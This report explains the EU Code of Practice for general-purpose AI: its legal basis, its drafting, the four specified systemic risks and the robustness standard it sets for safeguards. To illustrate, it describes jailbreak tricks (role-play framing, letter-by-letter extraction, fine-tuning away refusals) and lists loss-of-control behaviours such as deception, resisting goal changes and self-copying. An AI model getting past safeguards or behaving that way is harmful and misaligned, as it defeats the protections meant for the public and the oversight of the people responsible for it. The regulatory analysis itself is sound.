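# Safeguards and jailbreak resistance in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

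## The AI Act's duties and how the Code was written

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. A company that signs and follows the Code has a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The chapters on transparency and copyright are open to every developer of a general-purpose model (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

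Those companies train their models to refuse certain requests and add filters around them, but users keep finding ways past both. A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter promises safeguards robust enough to withstand such attempts. The strength of that promise depends first on the AI Act, because the Code spells out duties that the Act already imposes.

### Which models the duties cover

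The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. The European Commission gives large generative models, which produce text, audio, images or video, as the typical example in its Q&A on the Act.

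Under the Act, a model becomes an "AI system" only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. In a chatbot, the model is the trained network that generates the replies, and the system is the whole app, including any software between the user and the network. The distinction matters because some safeguards work inside the model and others in the surrounding software. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the official text of the Safety and Security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, covers models, not systems. It nevertheless calls for signatories to consider the software in which a model will foreseeably be used, since that software can change how well a safeguard works.

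The heavier duties apply only to models "with systemic risk". The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model.

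A model can enter this class in two ways under Article 51 of the EU AI Act. It may have "high-impact capabilities", which evaluators establish with technical tools and benchmarks, or the Commission may designate it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, because it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once the computation used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are elementary arithmetic steps. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, would reach that threshold in just under twelve days.

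A provider (the Act's word for the company that places a model on the market) can contest the presumption. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that the provider has to demonstrate from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, despite the computation used to train it. Such challenges may become more common as training runs grow, because more models will presumably cross the 10²⁵ threshold while lagging well behind the most advanced ones. The Act measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models of the day, so that standard rises with each generation, but the threshold stays the same unless the Commission uses its power to change it. It was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated law of 27 July 2026.

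### The four duties

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* lays four duties on providers of models with systemic risk:

- **Point (a), evaluation.** They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing".
- **Point (b), risk management.** They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether these stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
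- **Point (c), incidents.** They must keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies, and to national authorities where appropriate.
- **Point (d), cybersecurity.** They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately.

Point (a) requires "adversarial testing", in which people act as attackers and try to make the model do what its developer wants to prevent, most obviously by trying jailbreaks. A company that declines to sign the Code must therefore still attack its own model and record the attempts in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks. *Recital 114*, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, calls for the necessary evaluations "in particular" before a model first reaches the market.

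Article 55 does not specify how well safeguards must withstand attack. Read literally, point (a) could be met by a provider that attacked its safeguards thoroughly and documented the results, even if they failed within minutes. Point (b) would then require the provider to mitigate the risk, but the article does not specify by how much. Most of what the Code adds on safeguards concerns this gap.

### Safeguards and two ways round them

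A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from causing harm. The Code's term for this is "safety mitigation".

Suppose a film club runs a chatbot that answers questions about films but must never give away an ending. The club has trained the model to decline requests for spoilers, which is called refusal training. It has also installed an output filter, a second program that reads every reply before the user sees it and blocks any spoiler. If a user asks who the murderer is, the chatbot politely declines.

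A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to reveal the ending despite its safeguards. A user might request a bedtime story in which a detective solves the same case, or ask for the murderer's name one letter at a time so that no single reply triggers the spoiler filter. The jailbreak doesn't change the model. The club can train the model to detect the bedtime-story trick, but the user can then look for another.

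A fine-tuning attack changes the model itself by training it further on a comparatively small set of examples. Companies routinely fine-tune models for legitimate reasons, such as teaching them a house style. An attacker would train the film model on questions about endings, each paired with a frank answer. The model already contains the endings, and the new training removes its tendency to refuse, so a plain question is then enough to get one. The attacker needs either the model weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model) or access to a service through which the developer lets customers fine-tune. Someone who has the weights can also run the model without the output filter, which is separate from the model.

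So a safeguard may resist one kind of attack well and the other hardly at all. If the club had kept every ending out of the training data, a jailbreak would reveal little, and an attacker with the weights would first have to teach the model the plots. Samwald and colleagues list filtering training data as an example of a safeguard, along with refusal training and filters on inputs and outputs. They also list staged access, where a developer at first admits only vetted users or holds back the weights. They let the signatory choose among these safeguards.

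### What a signature is worth in law

Signing the Code is voluntary, and the duties of Article 55 apply either way. Signing changes how a provider can demonstrate compliance. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to do so until a European harmonised standard is published, meaning a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply, to the extent that the standard covers the duties. A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

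The Code gives its signatories less assurance of compliance than a harmonised standard would. Under its opening objectives, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. In principle, the AI Office could therefore accept that a signatory had followed every measure and still find it in breach of Article 55. A company also breaks no rule by declining to sign. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, likewise describes the Code as creating no legally binding obligations of its own.

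The European Commission and the AI Board, which brings together representatives of the 27 member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. The Commission promises that signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove their compliance in other ways. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to use other adequate means to show that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. A company that doesn't follow the Code on safety has to build its own case for compliance, and officials will probably read that case with the Code in mind.

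The EU AI Act originally allowed the Commission to approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a form of binding secondary legislation, which would have given the code "general validity within the Union". The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, removed that option. Under the Act's current *Article 56*, the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result. It must also keep monitoring whether the code achieves its objectives.

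### From first draft to final text

Article 56 made the AI Office responsible for having a code written. The Office could invite providers and national authorities to take part, with support from civil society, industry and academia. It left the writing to independent experts, whom it had appointed as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024).

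Working Group 1 handled transparency and copyright, and the other three groups produced the Safety and Security chapter. The AI researcher Matthias Samwald chaired Working Group 2, on assessing systemic risk. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired Working Group 3, on technical mitigation, which includes most safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired Working Group 4, on governance. Each of these three groups also had two vice-chairs, so the chapter's title page lists nine of the Code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs.

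Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), reports that nearly 1,000 stakeholders also took part, including academics, model developers, AI safety experts, member state representatives and civil society organisations. The European Commission, in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), gives the number as "over 1,000". Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs.

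The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, after a public consultation and a first workshop with providers. Participants had two weeks to comment, and the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) reports that the chairs received 354 written submissions. The second draft followed on 19 December, three weeks after comments closed. In it, the chairs reorganised the text into objectives, commitments and measures, and added some preliminary performance indicators. Article 56 calls for such indicators "as appropriate", but the final Safety and Security chapter has none.

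Comments on the second draft closed on 15 January 2025. The chairs had planned a third draft for the week of 17 February, but it appeared on 11 March, with 16 commitments on safety and security. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the European Commission still expected the final text in May. Developers, governments and campaigners were meanwhile pressing for different changes. The experts delivered the final text on 10 July, 69 days after the AI Act's deadline of 2 May.

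The duties took effect 23 days later, on 2 August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce them. If the experts had failed to finish the Code by 2 August, or if the AI Office had found their text inadequate, Article 56 would have allowed the Commission to lay down common rules instead. By July the number of safety and security commitments had fallen from 16 to ten.

### The ten commitments

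The chapter centres on a cycle that a signatory must complete at least once before it places a model on the market. The signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards or security measures and starts again from identification. The remaining commitments cover planning, responsibility and reporting. The table follows the numbering of Samwald and colleagues.

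| Commitment | What the signatory undertakes | Bearing on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety and Security Framework | Write, apply and update a standing document on how it manages systemic risk | The Framework outlines the safeguards that each level of risk would require |
| 2. Risk identification | Identify the model's systemic risks, including four that every signatory must assess | Indirect: settles what the safeguards have to prevent |
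| 3. Risk analysis | Evaluate the model, estimate probability and severity of harm, monitor it after release | Evaluations must cover how safeguards perform under attack |
| 4. Risk acceptance | Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable | The decision must allow for the chance that someone circumvents the safeguards |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Put appropriate safeguards in place | Contains the standard of robustness |
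| 6. Security mitigations | Protect the model against theft and unauthorised access | A thief who has the weights can remove safeguards |
| 7. Model Reports | Report to the AI Office on each model's risks and how it has reduced them | The report describes the safeguards and their limitations |
| 8. Responsibility | Assign staff and resources to managing systemic risk | Indirect |
| 9. Serious incidents | Track and report serious incidents | Reports must cover any safeguard failure that contributed |
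| 10. Documentation | Keep detailed records and, where necessary, publish summaries | Records describe the safeguards; summaries omit details that would help attackers |

Commitment 5 is the only one of the ten commitments with a single measure. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", but sets no numerical threshold. A signatory has to work out what is sufficient from Commitment 4, which requires safeguards to be strong enough to keep systemic risks acceptable. The signatory defines the criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them to the AI Office.

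## Which risks the Code treats as systemic

Commitment 2 requires signatories to identify the systemic risks that stem from their models, because a signatory can't judge whether its safeguards are strong enough until it knows what they have to prevent. The Code sets no standard for safeguards against risks that aren't on the resulting list.

### Specified risks and the open search

Measure 2.1 requires signatories to include four risks on the list of systemic risks for every model the chapter covers: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Code calls these "specified systemic risks". A signatory has to include them even if it believes the model is too weak to pose them. It can find such a risk acceptable only after analysing it.

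The signatory must also search for other systemic risks. Samwald and colleagues set out three steps:

1. The signatory compiles a list of risks that could stem from the model and could be systemic. It works from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
2. It analyses the relevant characteristics of each candidate, such as its nature and sources.
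3. It decides on that basis which candidates are systemic risks.

For the first step, the Code gives a long list of examples that signatories "will draw upon". The examples include major accidents, damage to public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy, harm to the environment, concentration of power, false or hateful content, child sexual abuse material, and intimate images made or shared without the subject's consent. Signatories must also take into account incidents and near misses involving their own or similar models, and any relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel.

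The second step uses three "essential characteristics" from Article 3(65), the AI Act's definition of systemic risk: the link to high-impact capabilities, the significant impact on the EU market and the ability to spread at scale. Six other characteristics contribute but are not essential. A candidate is more likely to qualify if the risk grows with the model's capabilities or reach, if the harm comes quickly, sets off other harms or is hard to reverse, or if a few people could cause disproportionate damage. The Code assigns no weights to these, so two signatories could reach different answers about the same candidate.

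Suppose a company has built a model that can hold hours of spoken conversation, and some early users have become dependent on it. The company has to consider this risk because public mental health is one of the Code's examples. It would then ask whether the harm depends on abilities that only the most advanced models have. If much simpler chatbots do the same harm, the company could conclude that the risk isn't systemic and assess it no further. It could not do this with a cyber-attack risk, because the Code already lists cyber offence as a systemic risk.

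CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the chapter as requiring providers to always assess the four risks, and says providers are "also expected to identify" others. Measure 2.1 is firmer, since it uses "will identify" for both groups of risks. The sample *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows what a company might write. In it, the company assesses the four categories and then looks for additional risks "specific to the model's capabilities".

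Measure 2.2 requires the signatory to develop scenarios describing how each risk it has identified might materialise. For cyber offence, a scenario might feature a criminal group that jailbreaks the model and uses it to find flaws in hospital software. The company's testers would learn from such a scenario what the attackers want and which safeguards they would have to get past. However, the measure requires only an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail, and it doesn't require any scenario to include an attack on the safeguards.

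### What the four definitions cover

The CBRN entry covers risks from enabling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. This includes "significantly lowering the ..." for malicious actors and significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. The model's help may involve weapons or dangerous materials, at any stage from design to use, including acquisition, release and distribution.

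Cyber offence covers risks from enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical infrastructure. The same two tests apply. A model might meet them by finding vulnerabilities automatically, writing exploit code, assisting during an attack or extending it to more targets. A crude phishing email would presumably not meet them, even if a chatbot made it easy to produce.

The test of barriers to entry concerns who can attack. If making a toxin takes years of laboratory training, a model that can guide an untrained person through the process has lowered the barrier. The test of impact concerns how much damage attackers can do. A model might give skilled hackers no new knowledge and still let them attack a thousand companies at once instead of ten. Either effect is enough, so a developer can't dismiss the risk just by showing that beginners still fail with the model's help.

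Both tests compare what attackers could do with and without the model, but the definitions don't specify a baseline, so the signatory's choice of baseline could decide the result. A signatory might compare its model with textbooks and a search engine, or with rival models already on sale. If it chose rival models, a model exactly as helpful to attackers as its rivals would lower no barrier, and every developer could say the same about its own model.

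The result also depends on which version of the model the signatory examines. A version that refuses every dangerous request appears to lower no barriers, although it may lower them after a jailbreak. Under the Code's glossary, "model" in risk assessment generally covers all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced ones with few or no safeguards. A signatory therefore can't assess only the safeguarded version it offers the public.

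Loss of control has neither of the two tests, because it needs no malicious actor. The entry covers the danger that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. Samwald and colleagues list traits and behaviour from which such risks may emerge:

- the model's aims diverge from human intent or values;
- it reasons about itself, copies itself or improves itself;
- it deceives people, resists changes to its goals or seeks power;
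- it creates or improves AI models or systems autonomously.

Because of the word "reliably", the entry could cover a model that only occasionally ignored an instruction to stop, provided that the consequences were serious enough to meet Article 3(65). Refusal training would be of limited use here, since it is meant to make a model decline harmful requests from users, and there may have been no such request.

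The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It singles out long exchanges with a model and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

Recital 110, which explains systemic risk in the AI Act's preamble, supports most of the Code's list of four risks. It names CBRN risks, including the ways models can lower barriers to entry, as well as offensive cyber capabilities, unintended control problems, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Manipulation has a weaker basis, because the recital refers instead to disinformation that threatens democratic values and human rights. The recital also mentions harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy, which are not among the four.

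The recital's breadth reflects its origin. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) states that the legislators took it almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, an international set of commitments for developers of advanced AI. Caroli helped write the AI Act as a European Parliament staffer.

### Weak safeguards as a source of risk

The Code also lists sources of systemic risk, which a signatory uses when it analyses candidate risks. Some are capabilities, such as the ability to evade human oversight. Others are propensities, such as a tendency to discriminate or make up information. The rest concern the model's design, release and surroundings. They include "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails", the danger of model theft, the number of users, and the balance between attackers and defenders.

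Poor resistance to jailbreaks matters before a signatory has chosen its final safeguards. For example, an image model might refuse to undress people in photographs but comply when a user calls the picture a costume study. When the signatory considers the risk of intimate-image abuse, it should then expect roughly the harm the model would do without the refusal. The vulnerability can also spread the risk, because a jailbreak that works on a model may work in many of the products built on it.

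Weak safeguards alone don't make a risk systemic. The risk must have the three essential characteristics, including the link to high-impact capabilities. If the image model does nothing that older models couldn't do, then even if the safeguard is poor, the company could conclude that the risk isn't systemic.

Recital 110 has a similar phrase, "the potential to remove guardrails", and the first two drafts of the Code used it almost word for word. The third draft added the word "adversarial". The older phrase better covers cases where a customer accidentally weakens a model's refusals by fine-tuning it. The final list of sources is explicitly non-exhaustive, so a signatory may still count such accidents, but the list does not mention them.

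### From six risks to four

In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues listed six types of risk that signatories would treat as systemic. They cut the list to five in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and to four in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

| Version | Risks that every signatory must treat as systemic | Other risks |
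|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research and development; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Signatories "may identify" more, such as large-scale privacy infringements. The chairs ask how to treat child sexual abuse material and intimate images |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; large-scale, harmful manipulation; large-scale, illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Signatories "commit to considering" privacy, child sexual abuse material, intimate images, major accidents and others |
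| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | A list "for potential consideration", which now includes discrimination |
| Final text, 10 July 2025 | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Examples that signatories "will draw upon" in the open search |

The first draft listed automated AI research as a separate systemic risk. The second draft moved it into "loss of human oversight", which covered models that evade oversight and models that could greatly accelerate AI development. The chairs then restored the name "loss of control" because respondents found it clearer. The final text includes a model's ability to create or improve AI autonomously among the possible causes of losing control.

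The definition of cyber offence became narrower and more precise. The first draft covered capabilities such as finding or exploiting vulnerabilities, which would have included much ordinary security work. From the second draft on, the risk had to involve large-scale, sophisticated attacks, and the final text added tests for lower barriers to attackers and greater impact. The CBRN entry had included the wording on barriers since the second draft. The final text extended that entry to release and distribution, but narrowed it by requiring the increase in impact to be significant.

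The third draft of the Code said that loss of control could result from technical failures, intentional modifications or "attempts to bypass safeguards", which include jailbreaks. The final entry on loss of control omits that sentence and lists only traits or behaviour of the model as causes. The practical effect is probably small, since the Code says only that risks "may" emerge from these causes, and it still treats the removal of guardrails as a source of risk. But a signatory that works from the definition alone could easily leave attackers out of its loss-of-control scenarios.

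The second draft included some practical criteria for choosing the risks. A risk had to be sufficiently recognised in major international frameworks, model providers had to be able to assess it meaningfully, and existing work had to show that at least parts of it could be assessed. The third draft dropped these practical criteria because they might change and might depend on a signatory's circumstances. It kept criteria that concern the risk itself, such as the speed of the harm. How well a risk can be assessed was therefore no longer an explicit criterion for listing it.

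### The objections to the third draft

Complaints about the balance of the list began with the first draft, when the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights group, objected that the list neglected evidenced risks to fundamental rights in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" (CDT, 2024). The third draft then removed large-scale discrimination, the only listed risk that was mainly about fundamental rights.

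In late March 2025, current and former members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president. Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the member states during Spain's Council presidency, also signed the letter. They argued that legislators had never intended to make the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. In their view, the chairs had confused the criteria for deciding which models pose systemic risk with the risks those models create. Once a model is classified as posing systemic risk, they wrote, its provider must assess all its systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights.

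The Ada Lovelace Institute, Avaaz, ARTICLE 19, the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation and others made a similar case in a joint letter to Virkkunen, *Civil society's urgent warning*. They argued that the third draft had made investigating risks optional and left companies to choose which ones to investigate. They also argued that it would push responsibility onto the businesses that build on a model, and that outside assessors would examine only the risks the provider had picked.

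The third draft largely supports the critics. The chairs wrote of additional risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". They also described risk tiers, the levels that a signatory uses to judge whether a risk is acceptable, as mandatory for the four selected risks but "optional for other systemic risks", in a passage that Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues quote. Still, only discrimination had been removed from the compulsory list. Privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images had never been on it, but the third draft dropped the second draft's commitment to consider them.

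The chairs replied in the draft that some of the excluded risks were serious but "better addressed" through the AI Act's rules for AI systems and three other EU laws: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restrains the most powerful technology companies. The civil society letter also quotes an explainer in which the chairs said they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories responded that only one of those frameworks made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse content.

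In CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the group goes through the four laws and finds gaps in each:

- The AI Act's rules for systems may not apply to a product at all, even if a model with systemic risk powers it. Where the rules for high-risk systems do apply, the provider has to manage only risks that it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. It can do little about a bias that lies in somebody else's model.
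- The GDPR's application to a given model depends on a case-by-case assessment of whether the model is anonymous.
- The DSA's duty to assess systemic risks falls on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company that only develops models has no such duty.
- The DMA applies to designated "gatekeepers" and contains no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights.

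Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compared general-purpose models to car engines. Authorities set safety standards for the engine rather than certify every vehicle built with it. The comparison fits bias well, because thousands of products can inherit bias from a single model. It fits less well when harm depends mainly on how a product uses the model, as when an employer lets a chatbot rank job applicants. *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, also made the risk list one of its two main points.

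Events in 2026 tested the chairs' reliance on other laws. Paola Bellissens of the European Audiovisual Observatory reports that on 26 January the Commission opened a DSA investigation into X over Grok, X's built-in chatbot. Users had been using it to produce nude images of women and children on a large scale. The Commission could act under the DSA because X is a very large platform. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* points out that the same law may not cover standalone apps that undress people in photographs. Relying on other laws therefore works for Grok on X, but may not work for a similar model used elsewhere.

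### Hugging Face's doubts about the risks that stayed

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models, thought the compulsory list was too long. Its *EU AI Act* (2025), published soon after the third draft, accepts cyber offence as a concrete risk that developers can measure and mitigate, but disputes the other three. On biological weapons, it cites a study that found current language models and biological tools posed no immediate risk. The company sees no convincing evidence that the most advanced models play a major part in misinformation on platforms, and it describes loss of control as "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard.

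Hugging Face complained that, in practice, nobody could show due diligence on a risk without an agreed way to measure it. A rich developer could commission tests that sounded relevant, but small teams and open projects rely on shared scientific methods. The company therefore proposed moving the three risks to the list of other types, at least until the next review of the Code. In an earlier post on the first draft, also headed *EU AI Act*, it had warned that effort spent on such categories would take resources away from better-evidenced risks.

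CDT and Hugging Face both objected that the list gave too much weight to harms that might happen and too little to harms that already had. CDT wanted fundamental rights on the compulsory list, while Hugging Face wanted a shorter list.

### What Article 3(65) supports

The dispute is about two parts of Article 3(65). A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", and its impact may come from the models' reach or from actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm, including to fundamental rights.

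The chairs were right that the definition contains a filter. In its opening words, "specific to" describes the risk, and that phrase would be almost redundant if every serious risk from an advanced model qualified. The negotiators and the civil society groups relied on the part about reach and harm to argue that the risks of a model in this class need no further narrowing.

It's much less clear how many risks the filter removes. "Specific to" could mean that only the most advanced models pose the risk, or more loosely that their advanced capabilities make it substantially worse. Recital 110 lists bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as examples of systemic risk, but the strict reading would exclude most cases of them. A recital can't override an article, but it is a natural guide to an ambiguous one, and recital 110 supports the looser reading.

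The rules for classifying models also suggest that systemic risks are not limited to those peculiar to frontier capabilities, because the Commission can designate a model for its impact even if it falls below the computing threshold. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which might qualify because of its number of users. If only frontier risks counted, a model designated for its reach could be subject to the full set of duties but have hardly any risks to apply them to.

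CDT also argued that discrimination can qualify as a systemic risk. It cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers. If that pattern is general, the risk grows with capability. However, the finding concerns one form of prejudice, and small models discriminate too, so it supports only the looser reading of "specific to". Intimate-image abuse is harder to fit under either reading, because less advanced models can also produce such images.

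Article 3(65) contains no exception for risks that another law covers, so these risks can be systemic even if other laws deal with them better. CBRN attacks and hacking are also crimes under other laws, and the chairs kept both on the list. Overlap may still be a sensible reason to spend less effort on a risk.

The words "reasonably foreseeable" weaken Hugging Face's case. Even if a finding shows that current models pose no immediate biological risk, such a risk could still be foreseeable, and models have become far more capable since March 2025. The recital's references to CBRN and to problems of control also make it hard to call the chairs' choice arbitrary. Like the second draft, the final Code recognises a precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet assess completely, and it says that signatories should take the trajectory of research into account.

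Hugging Face has a better point about manipulation. If advanced capabilities contribute little to the spread of false information, misinformation fails the same test that kept discrimination off the list. The final definition partly addresses this by focusing on personalised persuasion in long conversations, which a more capable model might well do better. But the chairs never showed that manipulation meets the strict reading of "specific to" more clearly than discrimination does.

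### What the final text restored

The final text left discrimination off the list of specified risks, but it set much stricter requirements for identifying other risks. It dropped the third draft's heading "for potential consideration", and Signatories must now consider all five types of risk and draw on the examples, which now include public mental health and concentration of power. The final text also added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" as a source of risk. Growth with a model's reach became a contributing characteristic, so the number of people a model affects now has some weight in deciding whether a risk is systemic.

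*The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by the human rights organisation WITNESS, welcomes the result as a clearer and more comprehensive approach that stops providers from ignoring certain risks. Signatories do have to consider those risks in the first step, but they may later set one aside because a link to high-impact capabilities is still an essential characteristic of systemic risk. The chairs hadn't changed their view either. In a statement on the final chapter, which appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they called that link the "core component" of the definition and asked the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

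xAI, Grok's developer, shows what this means for a signatory. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed*, from a group that investigates online platforms and AI, argues that by signing the chapter xAI committed itself to identifying risks from child sexual abuse material and intimate images. The report places those words in Appendix 1.4, the list of specified risks. They are actually in Appendix 1.1, among the examples for the open search, and the difference is important. If Grok's model comes under the chapter, xAI has to consider these risks, but it may conclude that they aren't systemic.

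The AI Office could reject such a conclusion, since following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. In the second draft, the Office noted that systemic risk must mean the same thing for every provider, whether or not it has signed the Code, and that parts of the list might belong in the Office's own guidelines. But unless the Office objects, a signatory that rules out intimate-image abuse at this stage has no duty under the Code to make its safeguards against that abuse resistant to jailbreaks.

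## How strong safeguards must be before a model is released

Once a signatory has identified and analysed a model's systemic risks, it must decide whether they are acceptable. Commitment 4 governs that decision, and Commitment 5 covers the safeguards the signatory may need to make the risks acceptable. Neither commitment defines "acceptable", so the signatory's own criteria determine how strong its safeguards must be.

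### Risk tiers

Measure 4.1 requires the signatory to set out its criteria in its Safety and Security Framework. For most risks the criteria take the form of "systemic risk tiers", which are levels on a scale of danger. Samwald and colleagues attach three conditions to them:

- The tiers describe what the model can do. A signatory may add other metrics, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk.
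- They are measurable.
- At least one tier lies beyond the level that the model has reached.

Tiers describe capabilities, so refusal training shouldn't lower a model's tier, though filtering its training data might. The tier therefore shows roughly how dangerous the model would be if its safeguards failed. The signatory takes the safeguards into account later, when it judges whether the risk at that tier is acceptable.

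A company could make a cyber tier measurable by defining it as the ability to solve 60% of the tasks in a particular set of hacking challenges. A label such as "very dangerous" would not be enough. The Code does not prescribe the challenges or the percentage.

A company whose model reaches the top of its scale has to extend the scale. In its Framework, the company must also outline the safeguards and security measures that each tier would require, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. A company that expects to reach its next cyber tier in nine months, for example, then knows what it has to build by then.

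If tiers don't suit a risk, the signatory may use other criteria, unless the risk is one of the four specified systemic risks. For harm to public mental health, for example, it might use the rate of serious complaints from users. The signatory must also judge whether the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable. A model could stay just within the limit on every risk and still be too dangerous overall, but the Code gives no method for adding the risks up.

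### The safety margin

When the signatory applies its criteria, it must include a safety margin to allow for error. The model may become more capable after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, for example because the testers failed to bring out everything the model can do. The safeguards may also fail, and the Code's examples are mitigations "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted".

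The Code doesn't define "circumvent", "deactivate" or "subvert", but each fits a different kind of failure. A jailbreak circumvents a filter that is still running. A thief who runs stolen weights without the filter has deactivated it. Measure 5.1 uses "subvert" for a model that undermines its own safeguards.

Because of the margin, a signatory has to allow for the model's refusals failing, and can't call a risk acceptable merely because the model refuses dangerous requests in ordinary use. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate for the systemic risk", which leaves its size unclear. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was more specific, calling for numerical margins where possible, such as percentages, and otherwise for substitutes such as setting milestones conservatively. The chairs described safety margins in that draft as "still a developing practice".

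Numerical margins work best for errors of measurement. If a tier begins at 60% on a test, for example, a company can act as soon as its model scores 45%. The failure of safeguards is harder to quantify because attackers look for weak points. A company whose filter stopped 99% of attacks last month can't assume that it will stop as many next month, when attackers have had more time to study it.

### The decision to proceed

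Under Measure 4.2, a signatory will proceed with a model's development, release or use only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. A company that finds an unacceptable risk in a partly trained model therefore can't continue training it or use it internally until the risk is acceptable, even if no customer has access yet.

If the risks are not acceptable, the signatory must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it, as necessary. After adding safeguards or security measures, it must repeat the whole assessment, so it can't assume that a new filter has solved the problem.

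The same steps apply if the signatory can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. For example, if a researcher tells a company that she will publish a reliable jailbreak in a month, the company has to act on that knowledge rather than treat its safeguards as sound until she publishes.

The signatory itself decides whether to release the model. In its Model Report, it must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe its safety margins and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The AI Office normally gets the report by the time the model goes on the market, but Measure 4.2 doesn't require the signatory to wait for the Office's approval.

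### What "sufficiently robust" adds

Measure 5.1 sets the standard for the safeguards themselves in one sentence and a list of examples. Safeguards must be appropriate, "including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the signatory must take its release and distribution strategy into account.

In the Code's glossary, "including" introduces the minimum that a term requires. A safeguard that breaks down under attack is therefore not appropriate, even if it works well with ordinary users.

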